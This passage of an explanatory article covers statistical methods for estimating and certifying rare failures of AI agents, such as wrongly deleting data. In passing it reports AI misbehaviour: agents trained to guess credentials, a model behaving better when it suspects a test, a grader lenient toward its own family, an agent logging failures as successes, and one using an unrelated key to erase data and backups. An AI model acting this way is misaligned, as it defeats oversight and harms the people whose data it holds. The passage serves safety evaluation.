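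One safeguard is to keep some kinds of near miss out of training and use them only for testing. If the training measure improves by 90% and the reserved one by 10%, the old conversion factor is no longer reliable. Anthropic follows part of this approach. It says that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations do not share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. The safeguard weakens if developers keep choosing the version of the agent that scores best on the reserved measure, because they are then optimising for it too, though more slowly.

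Training can also accidentally teach an agent to violate rules. Anthropic found that some of Mythos 5.1's training environments had rewarded guessing credentials, and that the behaviour had spread to other computer-use environments. It removed the faulty environments from later training runs. This is a reason to test for a fault outside the setting where the agent learned it, both before and after a repair.

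A lower violation rate may also mean that the agent behaves better only when it suspects a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the reduction from 39% to 3.1% could therefore be specific to testing, but it is impossible to tell how much from the figures alone.

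### Automated graders

The company may also use a surrogate without noticing. If a language model checks the agent's logs for data loss on each ticket, the test counts the model's verdicts rather than actual losses.

The grader's specificity is the share of clean tickets that it correctly clears. At 99.9% specificity, it raises about ten false alarms per 10,000 tickets, or about ten for every real loss if the true loss rate is 1 in 10,000. The 45,800-ticket test allows four losses, but the grader would raise about 46 false alarms, so even an agent that never destroyed anything would fail.

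Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve this. An agent at the unacceptable rate causes only about seven more losses in 45,800 tickets than an agent as good as its developers hope, and the number of false alarms varies by about that much from one test to another. People therefore have to review the flagged tickets, which takes about 50 hours for fifty flags at an hour each. Checking every ticket for five minutes would take 3,800 hours.

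Missed losses are more dangerous because nobody reviews a ticket that the grader has cleared. If the grader misses 20% of losses, the company has to divide its upper bound by 0.8, which raises it from 2 to 2.5 in 10,000. Without this correction, the risk of certifying an unacceptable agent rises from 5% to about 14.5%. To bring that risk back to 5%, the company would have to run about 57,000 tickets and still allow only four detected losses.

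When an agent is compared with engineers, the grader's misses matter most if it misses a larger share of one group's failures than the other's. Suppose the agent destroys data twice as often as the engineers, but the grader catches 90% of the engineers' losses and only 60% of the agent's, because the agent logs its work as successful. The agent then appears to destroy data only 1.33 times as often as the engineers.

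The company can measure what share of losses the grader catches by planting known ones. If it plants 60 losses and the grader finds them all, the company can be 95% confident that the grader catches at least 95% of similar losses. If the grader finds 48, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of about 70%. The planted losses have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because a grader that catches a missing table may still miss a table with one wrong column.

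A review can miss a failure before any grading begins if it leaves out the transcripts that contain it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first scan for past incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access. A fourth incident was later found in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

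This is reassuring, especially given the size of the search. But as a test of the search itself, four successes out of four show only that it catches at least 47% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. Planting several dozen realistic incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of that percentage.

Graders can also share faults with the agents they judge. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to judge Mythos 5.1 in its automated audit. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Anthropic could reduce this problem by hiding the agent's identity and using another developer's model as the grader, but models trained on similar material may still make similar mistakes.

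The answer key can also be wrong. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. According to Princeton University, almost every agent had better safety scores on these 26 tasks than on the full set, so some of the apparent violations had come from errors in the benchmark.

### Endpoint committees

Drug trials often send suspected heart attacks, strokes and other events to a clinical endpoint committee, whose specialists apply a written definition to each case without knowing which treatment the patient received. A large Cochrane review in 2016 found that, on average, using the committee's judgements instead of those of local doctors barely changed the estimated effect of treatment. This suggests that local doctors' judgements are often good enough for comparing two groups, at least when errors affect both equally.

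However, committees can change the counts a great deal, and this matters more when the count is compared with a fixed limit. In PURSUIT, a 1990s trial of the anti-clotting drug eptifibatide, the committee found that about 15% of patients had died or had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with about 9% according to local doctors. The committee examined cases flagged as suspicious in the trial's records, including some that doctors had not reported as heart attacks.

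The ticket company could use the grader in the same way, to select cases for a committee of database specialists. It should set the grader to flag anything doubtful, because extra flags only take up reviewers' time, while a missed loss can get a dangerous agent certified. A random check of cleared tickets would add little. If reviewers found no losses in 1,000 of them, the upper bound on missed losses would still be 30 in 10,000, or 15 times the company's limit. Reviewers would learn more from planted losses and from tickets that the grader only narrowly cleared. Two reviewers who each overlook 20% of losses would together overlook only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but two copies of the same grading model would probably overlook many of the same losses.

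## Estimating rare failures by simulation and extrapolation

Testers of an AI agent can repeat and alter their trials in ways that doctors can't. A patient can take a drug for the first time only once, and doctors may not raise a patient's risk of liver failure to make it easier to study. Testers can run an agent thousands of times on the same ticket, or restore it to the middle of a task and let it continue in a hundred different ways. They can also alter a copy of the agent so that a rare mistake becomes common, then correct their estimate of its frequency for the alteration.

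The correction is possible because a language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A tester with access to these probabilities can see how likely the model was to write a dangerous command, even when it wrote a harmless one.

### Importance sampling

The company can start by changing the mix of tickets in the test. In the earlier example, the agent's loss rate was 4.1 in 10,000 on layout changes and 0.1 in 10,000 on other tickets. Layout changes were a tenth of real tickets but half of the test, so the agent's overall loss rate appeared to be 2.1 in 10,000 instead of 0.5.

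Importance sampling corrects this by giving each loss a weight, which is how common that kind of ticket is in real work divided by how common it is in the test. A loss on a layout change has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and any other loss has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The expected rate per 10,000 tickets is then:

0.5 × 4.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.5

In general, if p(x) is the probability of case x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N cases is:

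p̂ = (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average as long as the test gives every possible failure some chance of occurring.

Changing the mix of tickets only halves the number the company needs for a given precision, because the agent rarely fails even on layout changes. Altering the agent can reduce that number much further. Suppose an agent destroys data only when it makes two mistakes in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so its loss rate is 1 in 10,000. An altered copy makes each mistake half the time, so it destroys data in a quarter of its runs, and each loss has a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. In 400 runs, the company would expect 100 losses and an estimate of 100 × 0.0004/400, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 1.3 million tickets to match that precision.

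### How the weights can mislead

Suppose the two mistakes lead to a wrong deletion, but the original agent also overwrites a live table on 1 ticket in 10,000. Its true loss rate is then 2 in 10,000, the company's limit. The altered copy deletes so often that it overwrites a table only once in a million runs. In 400 runs it will almost certainly not overwrite one, and the company will estimate half the true rate. If it does overwrite one, that single loss has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 25%. The method is still correct on average, but only because a few estimates that are far too high balance many that are too low.

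Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (p²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here p is the true failure rate, r is the altered model's failure rate, and χ² measures how much the altered model's mix of failures differs from the original's. When deletions are the only losses, r is 1/4 and χ² is zero, which gives the 9% error above. With overwriting included, χ² is about 62,500 and the standard error is 25 times the true rate.

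Testers often check for uneven weights by calculating an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

A hundred losses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. A low value is a useful warning, but a high value provides little reassurance because it can occur even when the test misses much of the risk. In the deletion example, the 100 observed losses all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 100 even though the test has missed half of the risk. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which uses effective sample size to guide training but not to certify the result.

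### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the agent as it is and spends more of the testing on runs that are getting closer to a failure. If a failure requires passing through K stages, its probability is a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(stage K | stage K − 1)

Suppose there are four stages and the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each. The company starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 pass the first stage. It copies each of those ten times, continues all 1,000 copies to the second stage, and so on. After 4,000 partial runs, the company multiplies the fractions that passed each stage to get an estimate near 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 19% of the estimate if all runs at the same stage have the same chance of passing it. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 complete runs for the same precision. The method resembles the earlier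 tests from prepared states, but the starting states come from the agent's own runs, so the company doesn't have to guess them.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a form of splitting to text. They pause a model's partly written answers at several points and use signals from inside the model to group them by how likely each answer seems to end in the rare event. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations. If they make ten copies of a promising answer with a weight of 0.01, each copy gets a weight of 0.001, so the total weight stays the same. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, but poor grouping makes it less precise. They can also reuse the same answers for a different definition of the event, which is harder with a model altered to produce one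 particular failure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. The search runs through the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of through text. The models have only one, two or four layers, which made it possible to check the results against 4.3 billion random inputs. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000.

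Older methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero. The new method avoided most of these zero estimates, but its estimates can be biased because it samples from a fitted approximation of the activations that real inputs produce. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this approximation. The strongest competing method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. The competing method scored better under a heavy penalty, which a safety test should use because an underestimate can get a dangerous agent certified.

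### Harmful answers from language models

A model that refuses a harmful request once may not refuse it every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the model, 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer.

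Angell and colleagues estimated these rates by importance sampling, drawing answers from altered copies of the models that gave harmful answers more often. They chose the settings that minimised the estimated error and mixed in the original model to keep the importance weights from growing too large. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

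The check on the rarest cases was weak. If 1 in 10,000 answers to a request is harmful, a reference sample of 10,000 answers would contain one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers in the reference sample from their main comparison, so in the remaining rare cases the reference rate was more likely to be too high. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and any errors it made carry over into the estimates.

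Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was about 1 in 7 million, but it rose to about 1 in 700 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one request may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for another.

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalised it for moving too far from the original. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For these, they got a reliable reference value for the event's probability by adding up the original model's probability of writing the token at each step, whether or not the model wrote it.

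The tests used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). On GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. For texts of ten tokens, it needed about 350 samples on GPT-2 Small and 1,450 on Gemma-2 to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling needed about 87 million and 135 million, respectively.

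Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, proposed adapting methods from statistical physics that don't require training a copy. When Yang and colleagues tried them on their own events, the methods worked at moderate frequencies but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

These gains would not help the ticket company much. One of Yang and colleagues' events required three particular words in any order and had a probability of 1.98 in 10,000, almost exactly the company's limit. At that rate their method used more than four times as much computation as ordinary sampling, because training the copy took more computation than it saved. The accuracy is also too low, because the failure rates of the agent the developers hope for and the unacceptable one differ by a factor of four, and an estimate within a factor of ten can't distinguish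 them.

### Extrapolating from a less safe version

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model still makes a mistake that developers have trained it to avoid. Its examples are security flaws in short pieces of code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers compare the model's token probabilities before and after the training, and construct a series of versions that progressively reverse the training's effect. At some point in the series, the flaw becomes common enough to count.

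They then judge about 1,000 outputs from one such version and estimate the trained model's failure rate in two ways. One is importance sampling. The other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly along the series and extrapolates back to the trained model. They calculate the slope from how much the probabilities of the observed failures change with a small step along the series, so one batch is enough. The relationship is not guaranteed to be linear, but 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates down to a few in 100,000.

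The next table shows five of the twelve results from the harder coding tasks. Coverage is the share of the directly counted failures whose exact code also appeared among the altered version's failures. The last two columns divide each estimate by the direct count, so 1 means the two match.

| Directly counted rate per 10,000 | Coverage | Straight line | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
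| 1.0 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, importance sampling put the failure rate about 77 times too low. The 95% interval for the ratio of the estimated rate to the true rate was only 0.008 to 0.02, because the calculation leaves out failures that never appeared in the batch. If the company had used the top of such an interval as an upper confidence bound, it would have certified an agent based on a failure rate that was far too low.

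Extrapolation did better where coverage was low, although it missed by a factor of eight in the third row. Disagreement between the two methods can serve as a warning, but both estimates in that row were far too low. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate coverage only because they had already counted the failures directly, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

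All these estimates apply to a given request or a known set of inputs. After release, a model may receive millions of untested requests, and a few of them may pose most of the danger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict how bad the worst of these requests will be.

They begin with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. They convert it into a score:

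ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should have a score where S is about 1/n, so its forecast score is −(ln n + b)/a.

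Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is therefore 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000. Although no single query in the original test would have seemed dangerous, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 1 in 2,400.

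Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the actual worst query. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

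These forecasts can't serve as 95% upper bounds, which may be too low at most 5% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Fitting a line to only ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not calculate its uncertainty.

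They also mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because they could calculate it without sampling. This measure misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

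Angell and colleagues improved the input to such forecasts by using their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also divided the rewordings at random, with 25 versions of each request, so nearly every request in the second group had another version of it in the first.

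### Simulated driving

Engineers who test driverless cars can make hazards more common in a simulator. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator that learns ordinary traffic from recordings of real driving, then adds hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a driver failing to yield. Each hazard has a condition that triggers it and a probability based on real crash data. For example, a rear-end hazard might become possible when a car comes within 20 metres of another moving at least 5 metres per second slower.

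A learning algorithm raises the probability of hazards at the moments when they are most informative. Sun and colleagues report that this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to deaths, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 simulated miles.

The estimate depends on the hazard probabilities in the simulator, however many simulated miles the car drives. If real pedestrians step into the road three times as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of such crashes will be about a third of the true rate. The ticket company faces the same risk with its weights. If layout changes are really a fifth of its tickets instead of a tenth, the agent's true loss rate is 0.9 in 10,000, but the company will estimate 0.5. A share that is correct before release can also become outdated afterward.

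### Finding, targeting and certifying

Most of these methods produce an estimate without a reliable upper bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) provides such a bound for systems such as cars and drones. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by the risk-management company DNV, explains the procedure in three steps: find, target and certify.

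Engineers begin with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe. In the first step, they search for the edge of the region where the system fails in a more realistic simulation, using a statistical model that suggests the most informative case to try next. In the second, they draw a fraction α of the test cases from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal operation. This mixture keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − α), so no single failure can dominate the estimate. In the third, they calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with confidence 1 − β:

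bound = p̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results. The bound holds for any number of cases, even if the engineers have misjudged where the failures are.

One test in the study involved a car that must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. The researchers calculated the supposedly safe set by assuming hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, then simulated gentler braking of 3 metres per second squared. Failures clustered near the edge of the set. As the number of cases, N, grew, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary testing. A hundred times as many cases therefore made the gap about a hundred times smaller, rather than ten times smaller.

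That advantage matters most to someone who wants a precise figure. It doesn't help the ticket company, which only needs to show that its agent's failure rate is below 2 in 10,000. With α at one half and no failures, the formula requires about 86,000 tickets, while the ordinary failure-free test requires 15,000.

A tighter formula could close only part of this gap. If the agent's failures are all outside the targeted region, only the ordinary half of the tickets can reveal them. The company would need 15,000 ordinary tickets to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure from an unacceptable agent, so it would need 30,000 tickets in total. Targeted testing can shorten a clean test only if the company assumes it knows where the agent fails.

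DNV acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the simulator represents the real system well enough and the assumed operating conditions are appropriate. The ordinary ticket test depends on the same assumptions whenever the company runs it on copies of its databases.

### Long tasks with tools

All of these language-model studies looked at single responses, many of them very short. An agent closing a ticket may write thousands of tokens, run dozens of commands and read each result.

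Importance sampling is difficult for long runs because a run's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the original agent's probability for each token is 1% higher than the altered copy's, the weight is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but a few runs can still have nearly all the weight. One remedy is to use the altered copy only for the beginning of a run and then switch back to the original agent, as Angell and colleagues did for single answers.

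Tool responses don't affect the weights. If the original agent and the altered copy would get the same response to the same command, the probability of that response cancels out of the ratio. The company therefore doesn't need to know how likely a database is to return an error, as long as its test database returns errors as often as the real one. Conversations with customers are harder because the company would need a realistic simulated customer. Angell and colleagues give a formula for this case but did not test it.

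Splitting may suit long tasks better because it doesn't require altering the agent or having access to token probabilities. The company could save the complete state of the test computer whenever the agent is about to run a delete command, then restart from that point a hundred times. It would have to save the agent's memory and the database together, and it couldn't rewind an email or a change to an outside service. It should also continue the runs that never reach a delete command, because only those runs would reveal a loss caused by overwriting a table.

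## Combining test results with prior evidence

The ticket company usually knows something about its agent before the test begins. An earlier version may have closed thousands of tickets without destroying any data, or the agent's account may lack permission to permanently delete anything. Bayesian statistics lets the company use this evidence. The company writes down its belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results to get the posterior. Strong prior evidence can cut the number of tickets needed for the test by more than two-thirds, but if that evidence is misleading, the company may certify a dangerous agent after a short test.

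### Borrowing from earlier data

Suppose the earlier version closed 20,000 tickets without a loss, and the company considers each of them worth half a ticket in a test of the new version. It can use a power prior, which raises the old data's contribution to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ initial prior × (likelihood of old data)ᵃ × (likelihood of new data)

With a = 0.5 and an initial prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the old tickets count as 10,000. The company then needs only 5,000 new clean tickets, instead of 15,000, to bring the upper bound down to its limit of 2 in 10,000. But an agent that fails at that rate has a 37% chance of completing 5,000 tickets without a loss, so if the old record is a poor guide to the new version, the risk of false certification is 37% rather than 5%.

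Makers of medical devices borrow data in a similar way. SPYRAL HTN-OFF MED, a trial published in 2020, tested a catheter that lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves around the kidney arteries. The trial combined data from 251 new patients with data from 80 patients in a pilot study, under a rule that gave the pilot less weight if its results disagreed with the new ones. Average systolic pressure over 24 hours fell by 3.9 mmHg more with the treatment than with a sham procedure (95% interval 1.6 to 6.2).

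That rule would give the ticket company little protection. Blood pressure can be measured in every patient, so a conflict between old and new data soon shows up. But when failures are rare, a short test of the new agent can show none even if it is several times as dangerous as the old one, so the result matches the old agent's clean record.

The FDA allows Bayesian methods for both devices and drugs, under conditions. In its 2010 guidance on device trials, the FDA notes that good prior information is often available because many devices have physical, local effects and new models may differ only slightly from old ones. It asks manufacturers to discuss the prior with the agency in advance and to simulate how often the design would pass a device that should fail. The agency may tolerate a higher rate of false passes if it trusts the prior data, but it warns against a prior so strong that the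 device has nearly passed before the trial starts. In its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drugs and biological products, the FDA also asks companies to justify their priors in advance.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company without earlier data still needs a prior, and its choice can greatly change the number of tickets required. To reach 95% posterior confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean tickets if it starts from the uniform prior, but only about 19,200 with the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance. That reduction of about a third comes from the choice of prior and reflects no additional evidence about the agent.

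Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior distribution usually contains assumptions that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which they and other researchers have developed, requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Many prior distributions are consistent with that belief, and CBI uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after the test.

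For a clean test, the least favourable prior has just two possible failure rates. The 90% goes on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst that still fits the belief. The other 10% goes just above the limit, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from a good one. If θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p is the limit, the posterior confidence after n clean tickets is:

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

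The table gives the clean tickets needed for C = 95%, with ε at 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 | 3,900 |
| 50% | 32,700 | 15,500 |
| 10% | 57,100 | 27,100 |
| Classical failure-free test | 30,000 | 15,000 |

At a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000, CBI needs fewer tickets than the classical test, which uses no prior, only if the prior confidence is above about 56%. At 50%, it needs more, because CBI bounds the probability that a certified agent's failure rate exceeds the limit and the classical test does not.

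That guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. An agent at the 1 in 10,000 limit has a 44% chance of completing 8,300 tickets without a loss. Under the least favourable prior, 5% of certified agents are over the limit, because only 10% of the agents tested were over it. If developers who report 90% confidence are right only half the time, the share of certified agents over the limit could be 32%.

A loss during the test can also eliminate the reduction in tickets needed. Suppose no agent can do better than 1 in a million, because hardware sometimes fails. After one loss, the least favourable prior places the good agents at that rate, where a loss is least likely. The company then needs about 54,000 tickets in total, compared with 47,400 for the ordinary upper bound. However long the test runs, this partial belief can never support a claim below 1 in 100,000, because it doesn't specify how likely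 any lower rate is.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that a prior that is cautious for one question can be optimistic for another. Suppose the company has 90% prior confidence and 1,000 clean tickets. The prior that gives the highest chance of a loss on the next ticket puts the remaining 10% near a loss rate of 1 in 1,000. If the company reuses that prior to calculate its confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it gets 96% and certifies the agent, but the worst-case prior for that question gives only 91%.

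Careless record-keeping can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real hazard, and a log may record a failure without recording which kind it was. They find that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The ticket company should therefore record whether each failure destroyed data or only left a ticket unfinished.

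### Application to driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths per mile. With 90% prior confidence that a driverless car is 100 times as safe as human drivers, they calculated that the car would need to drive 69 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles. With only 10% prior confidence, CBI requires 476 million.

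A single death raises the requirement under the same formula from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while the classical requirement rises only to about 435 million. The increase is so large partly because Zhao and colleagues allow for cars with a death rate as low as one in 10¹⁵ miles, for which even one death would be extremely unlikely. Waymo's fleet had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and was involved in a fatal crash the following month, so it would have missed the target of 69 million miles without a death if crashes caused by other drivers counted.

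Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning and can stop the car. Engineers can verify such systems with conventional methods. However, stopping is not always safe, as when a Waymo stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Raising exposure gradually

The prior also affects how much risk the company takes on the first day of release. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple upper bound on the chance of an accident at the next use:

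risk ≤ P_L · q_L + (1 − P_L) · q_H

Here q_L is the claimed failure rate, P_L is the probability that the claim is true, and q_H is the worst plausible rate if the claim is false. Suppose the company is 90% confident in a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, but admits that the agent might fail on 1 ticket in 100 if its reasoning is wrong. The bound is then about 10 in 10,000, ten times the engineers' rate. Claiming 1 in a million instead would barely change the bound. Raising confidence in the original claim from 90% to 99% would lower the bound to about 1.1 in 10,000, so the company gains far more by checking its argument than by claiming a lower rate.

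Safe operation reduces this risk because an agent that fails on 1 ticket in 100 would soon produce a failure. The same researchers use this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) to plan a gradual release. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen level. If no accidents occur, the horizon moves further out and the operator can expand the release.

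Suppose the company is 90% confident that its agent cannot permanently destroy data at all, and knows nothing about the failure rate if that is false. After any number of tickets without a loss, the chance of a loss in an equal number of further tickets is at most 2.6%. A company that accepts this risk at each stage could double its total each time, from 1,000 tickets to 2,000, then to 4,000. If it accepts only a 1% risk per stage, it can increase the total by about 29% each time, and growing tenfold takes nine stages.

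The horizon is measured in tickets, so running more copies reaches it sooner. After 10,000 clean tickets, the next 10,000 take ten weeks at 1,000 a week, but only one week with ten times as many copies. The company also has to leave time between stages for losses to be discovered.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) defends a similar policy for driverless cars. It recommends releasing a car once evidence supports the expectation that it will meet its safety target, then using operational data to increase confidence. The paper considers conclusive proof before release impractical, especially if every software update requires a new road test. The policy is a reasonable way to handle unavoidable uncertainty, but early customers bear the risk, and a fault that appears only at large scale may go undetected in every small stage of deployment.

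### What could justify a strong prior

Zhao and colleagues propose looking at what share of the similar systems that developers verified in a similar way proved as safe as claimed. This evidence would be very hard to collect for AI agents. Showing that one earlier agent failed on at most 1 ticket in 100,000 takes 300,000 tickets without a failure. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of such claims hold, the company would need 29 earlier agents that all met the standard, which would take 8.7 million tickets in total. Only a developer with many agents already in use could have such a record, and its newest agent might run on a very different model.

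Reversible actions are more promising because the company can test the agent and its safeguards separately. Suppose the agent makes no wrong deletions in 3,000 tickets, which bounds the rate of wrong deletions at 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose the company also restores 300 deleted tables from backup without a failure, which bounds the failure rate of restoration at 1 in 100 with the same confidence. Both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence, and if the two kinds of failure are independent, they imply that data loss happens on at most 1 ticket in 100,000.

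If the company treats that as a 90% prior belief, which is common but not strictly valid, it needs 8,300 more clean tickets, for a total of 11,300 instead of 30,000. It can't count the first 3,000 towards the 8,300, because the prior already includes them.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that backups fail independently of the agent's wrong deletions. If backups fail half the time when the agent makes a wrong deletion, the loss rate could be 5 in 10,000, fifty times the estimate. At PocketOS, a single deletion by the agent also erased the backups. The company deploying the agent should therefore keep backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them, and test whether it can restore data after mistakes the agent has actually made.

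Limited permissions can provide strong evidence if they actually restrict what the agent can do. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* notes that an instruction in a prompt is not a permission boundary, so telling an agent never to delete live data doesn't justify a strong prior, though giving it an account that can't delete the data might. But the PocketOS agent got around the limits of its task by using a key from an unrelated file. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that calling such an agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it acquired the power to cause harm.

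Formal checks, which are mathematical proofs that a system follows a written rule, have the same limitation. The company could perhaps prove that none of the agent's account permissions allow permanent deletion, but the proof would not cover a stray key to someone else's account. The company could test the assumption that the agent can act only through its own account by searching for such keys and then trying to break out using the agent's own tools.

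A separate program that blocks an agent's dangerous commands also needs to be tested with that agent. Bishop and colleagues (2022) point out that the effectiveness of a vehicle's safety monitor cannot be estimated independently of the vehicle. Similarly, a blocker that catches 99% of one agent's dangerous commands may catch far fewer from an agent that writes them in an unfamiliar form.

### Safety cases

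Much of this evidence does not fit into a single formula. Engineers in several industries combine it in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The four parts of a safety case are scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

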